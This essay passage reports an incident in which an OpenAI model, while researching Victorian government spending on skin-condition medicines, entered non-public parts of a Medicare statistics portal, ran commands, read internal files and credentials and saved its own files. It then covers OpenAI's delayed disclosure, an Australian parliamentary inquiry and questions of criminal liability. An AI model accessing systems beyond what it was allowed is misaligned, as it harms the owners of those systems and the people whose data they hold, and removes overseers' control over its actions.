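The fullest public questioning of a developer took place in Australia, over a break-in that involved no code repository. An OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation environment had to find out how much the government spent on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that when the model had trouble finding the figures, it entered non-public parts of a government statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, read internal files and credentials, and saved its own files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

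Unlike the ExploitGym agents, this model was working on an ordinary research question. OpenAI therefore can't attribute the break-in to an instruction to hack something, but it might more easily argue that the break-in was hard to foresee.

The model entered the portal on 18 June. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, when it emailed a publicly listed address. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

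According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon also attributed the delay to staff thinking of the break-in as "a technical situation" and wanting to contact their technical counterparts, not ministers. He said OpenAI now notifies victims before it fully understands what happened, and had reported a more recent hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon supported mandatory reporting, which the government is considering.

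The government is also considering whether the break-in violated Australian law. The federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised, which raises the same difficulty as the American and British offences. Australian law makes it easier to attribute a guilty state of mind to a company, because prosecutors can point to a corporate culture that tolerated or led to the offence. But they would first have to treat the agent's access as an act of the company.

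Prosecutors could make little direct use of Kwon's testimony, because Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act prevents courts from relying on the truth of what witnesses tell a federal committee. They would have to prove the same facts from other evidence, such as OpenAI's internal records.
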